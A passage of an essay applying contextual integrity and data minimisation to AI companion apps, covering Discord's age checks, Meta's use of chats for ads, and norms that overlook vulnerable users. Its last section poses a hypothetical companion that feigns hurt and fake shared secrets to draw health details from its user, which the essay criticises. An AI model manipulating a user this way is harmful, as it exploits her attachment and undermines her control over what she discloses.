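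The talk used Discord's age checks and Meta's AI-driven advertising as examples of how the two approaches can differ. People have long joined Discord's chat groups without showing ID. That norm counts against a document check today, but it could disappear if every platform starts demanding documents. Data minimisation would still be grounds to question why Discord or its contractor needs a licence number and a home address to learn that someone is over 18, and why anyone should keep the image after deciding an appeal. But it gives little reason to object to a check that collects only what is needed, even if users think chatting with friends shouldn't require one.

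Meta's practice of using AI chats to choose advertisements tests the opposite weakness. If Meta defines its purpose as "personalised advertising", it can argue that the chats are relevant and that less revealing data would work less well. Under contextual integrity, the company's purpose doesn't determine whether the flow is appropriate. People who describe a bad week to a chatbot aren't seeking better advertisements, so the flow is inappropriate however useful it is to the advertiser.

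Nissenbaum's supporters are wary of merging contextual integrity with data minimisation. Nissenbaum herself rejects any definition of privacy that treats the absence of information flow as the ideal. *Position* counts data minimisation among the older approaches that protect people inadequately, and PrivaCI's *CI Washing Bingo*, a list of ways in which researchers misuse the theory, includes "CI as data minimization". Apthorpe's proposal avoids this criticism because it keeps the two tests separate. An operator would have to show both that its use of Dana's message fits the setting in which she wrote it and that it can't provide the companion using less data.

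Analysts can also expose context gaming at the evaluation stage, where they consider whose interests a flow serves and whether it respects users' autonomy. But they can do so only if the flow reaches that stage. When a practice matches what users expect, the analyst should next ask who taught them to expect it. If the operator did, the match shouldn't count in the practice's favour.

### When the majority sets the norm

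McDonald and Forte (2020) argue in *The Politics of Privacy Theories* that a theory based on norms can miss the privacy concerns of vulnerable people, because they have little say in what a society considers appropriate and those with power can make violations look normal. A test that starts from agreed norms may therefore approve information flows that harm the people who most need protection.

This matters for AI relationships because people may face ridicule if others find out about them. Most of the users Ma and colleagues interviewed worried about other people seeing their conversations. Suppose a companion app shows its name and the character's affectionate message on a locked phone. Someone who uses the app for jokes may not care who sees the notification, but it could end another user's marriage or make colleagues lose respect for them. This difference could easily be lost in a survey's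 average. Only about 6% of the ChatGPT users whom Tran and colleagues surveyed had discussed sexual or erotic subjects with it. If those users rated such notifications 10 out of 100 for appropriateness and everyone else rated them 80, the average would still be about 76.

In principle, Nissenbaum's evaluation stage answers the objection well, because severe harm to 6% of users can outweigh a slight convenience for the rest.

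An information flow that fits the majority's norm may never be evaluated. In his commentary on contextual integrity, *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel asks what happens when a technology reinforces an injustice without breaking any established norm. He suspects that such cases remain "under the radar". A credible complaint from a stigmatised group should therefore be enough to prompt an evaluation, even if most users are content with the flow.

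Prejudice can affect the evaluation too. An analyst who thinks that loving a chatbot is absurd may decide that the relationship has no purpose worth protecting, and so give little weight to anything that damages it. McDonald and Forte would avoid this by making vulnerability a core concept of privacy theory, drawing on feminist, queer-Marxist and intersectional thought. Schaub (2026) instead combines contextual integrity with dignity and the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what its members are actually able to do and be. Under either approach, the analyst would ask how exposure would harm the user before asking whether the relationship is admirable.

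Operators can act on this without waiting for theorists to agree. They can keep the fact that someone has an AI partner as confidential as the chats, use a neutral name on bank statements, and hide notification text by default. Most users lose almost nothing, and those with more to fear get protection without having to identify themselves.

### Harm before the information moves

All these objections concern what happens to information once someone has disclosed it. A companion can also wrong its user by the way it gets her to disclose it. Suppose Dana's companion asks about her health every evening, says it feels shut out when she changes the subject, and confides a "secret" of its own to encourage her. She eventually mentions the antidepressants. The operator keeps the message secure, uses it only to reply and never shows it to anyone. The objection is simple:

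1. Contextual integrity judges whether information flows appropriately.
2. Dana's message passes from her to her confidant, in confidence, as the norms of friendship allow.
3. She was nevertheless wronged, because the design used her attachment to draw the message out.
4. The theory therefore misses a privacy harm.

A controlled experiment could show whether a design has this effect. An operator would randomly assign new users to two versions of a character that differ only in whether it pretends to confide in them. Because the assignment is random, any large difference in what users disclose must come from the design. Suppose each version has 10,000 users, and 1,800 mention a health condition to the plain character but 2,700 to the confiding one. The confiding design has then drawn health information from about 900 people who would otherwise have kept it to themselves. Someone who read the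 conversations one at a time couldn't tell which 900 people these were, and might find nothing wrong in any conversation.

Companies can easily compare different versions of their data practices. Diamantis cites an account of how Facebook constantly adjusts its practices this way. The same kind of test could check Register and colleagues' prediction that people disclose more to software that seems to confide in them.

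Contextual integrity gives grounds to dispute the second premise. Friends aren't supposed to pry, and Nissenbaum's original norms of appropriateness covered what people may ask as well as what they may tell. The transmission principle can also account for pressure, since her examples of such principles include "coerced" and "reciprocal". The companion's reciprocity is fake. When two friends exchange secrets, each has one of the other's to keep, which is part of what makes confiding safe. The character has no secret to give, so Dana alone takes a risk, and her message only appears to meet the conditions on which friends confide.

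This reply works when the companion applies obvious pressure or pretends to reciprocate. It works less well when the character is only warm and attentive, since good friends are like that too, and people often feel better for having talked. At the evaluation stage, an analyst can ask whether the design respects Dana's autonomy and helps her confide on her own terms, but those questions are as much about manipulation as about privacy. The companion would have wronged her in much the same way if it had used her affection to sell her a subscription.

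Data minimisation doesn't settle the matter either. An operator can say that everything a user confides is "necessary" because a companion needs to know its user. A better test is why the companion asks a question. It might ask about Dana's tablets because she said yesterday that she felt dizzy, which serves her. But if it asks because people who discuss their health stay twenty minutes longer, the question serves the operator, who should have to remove it even if nobody else ever reads the answer.
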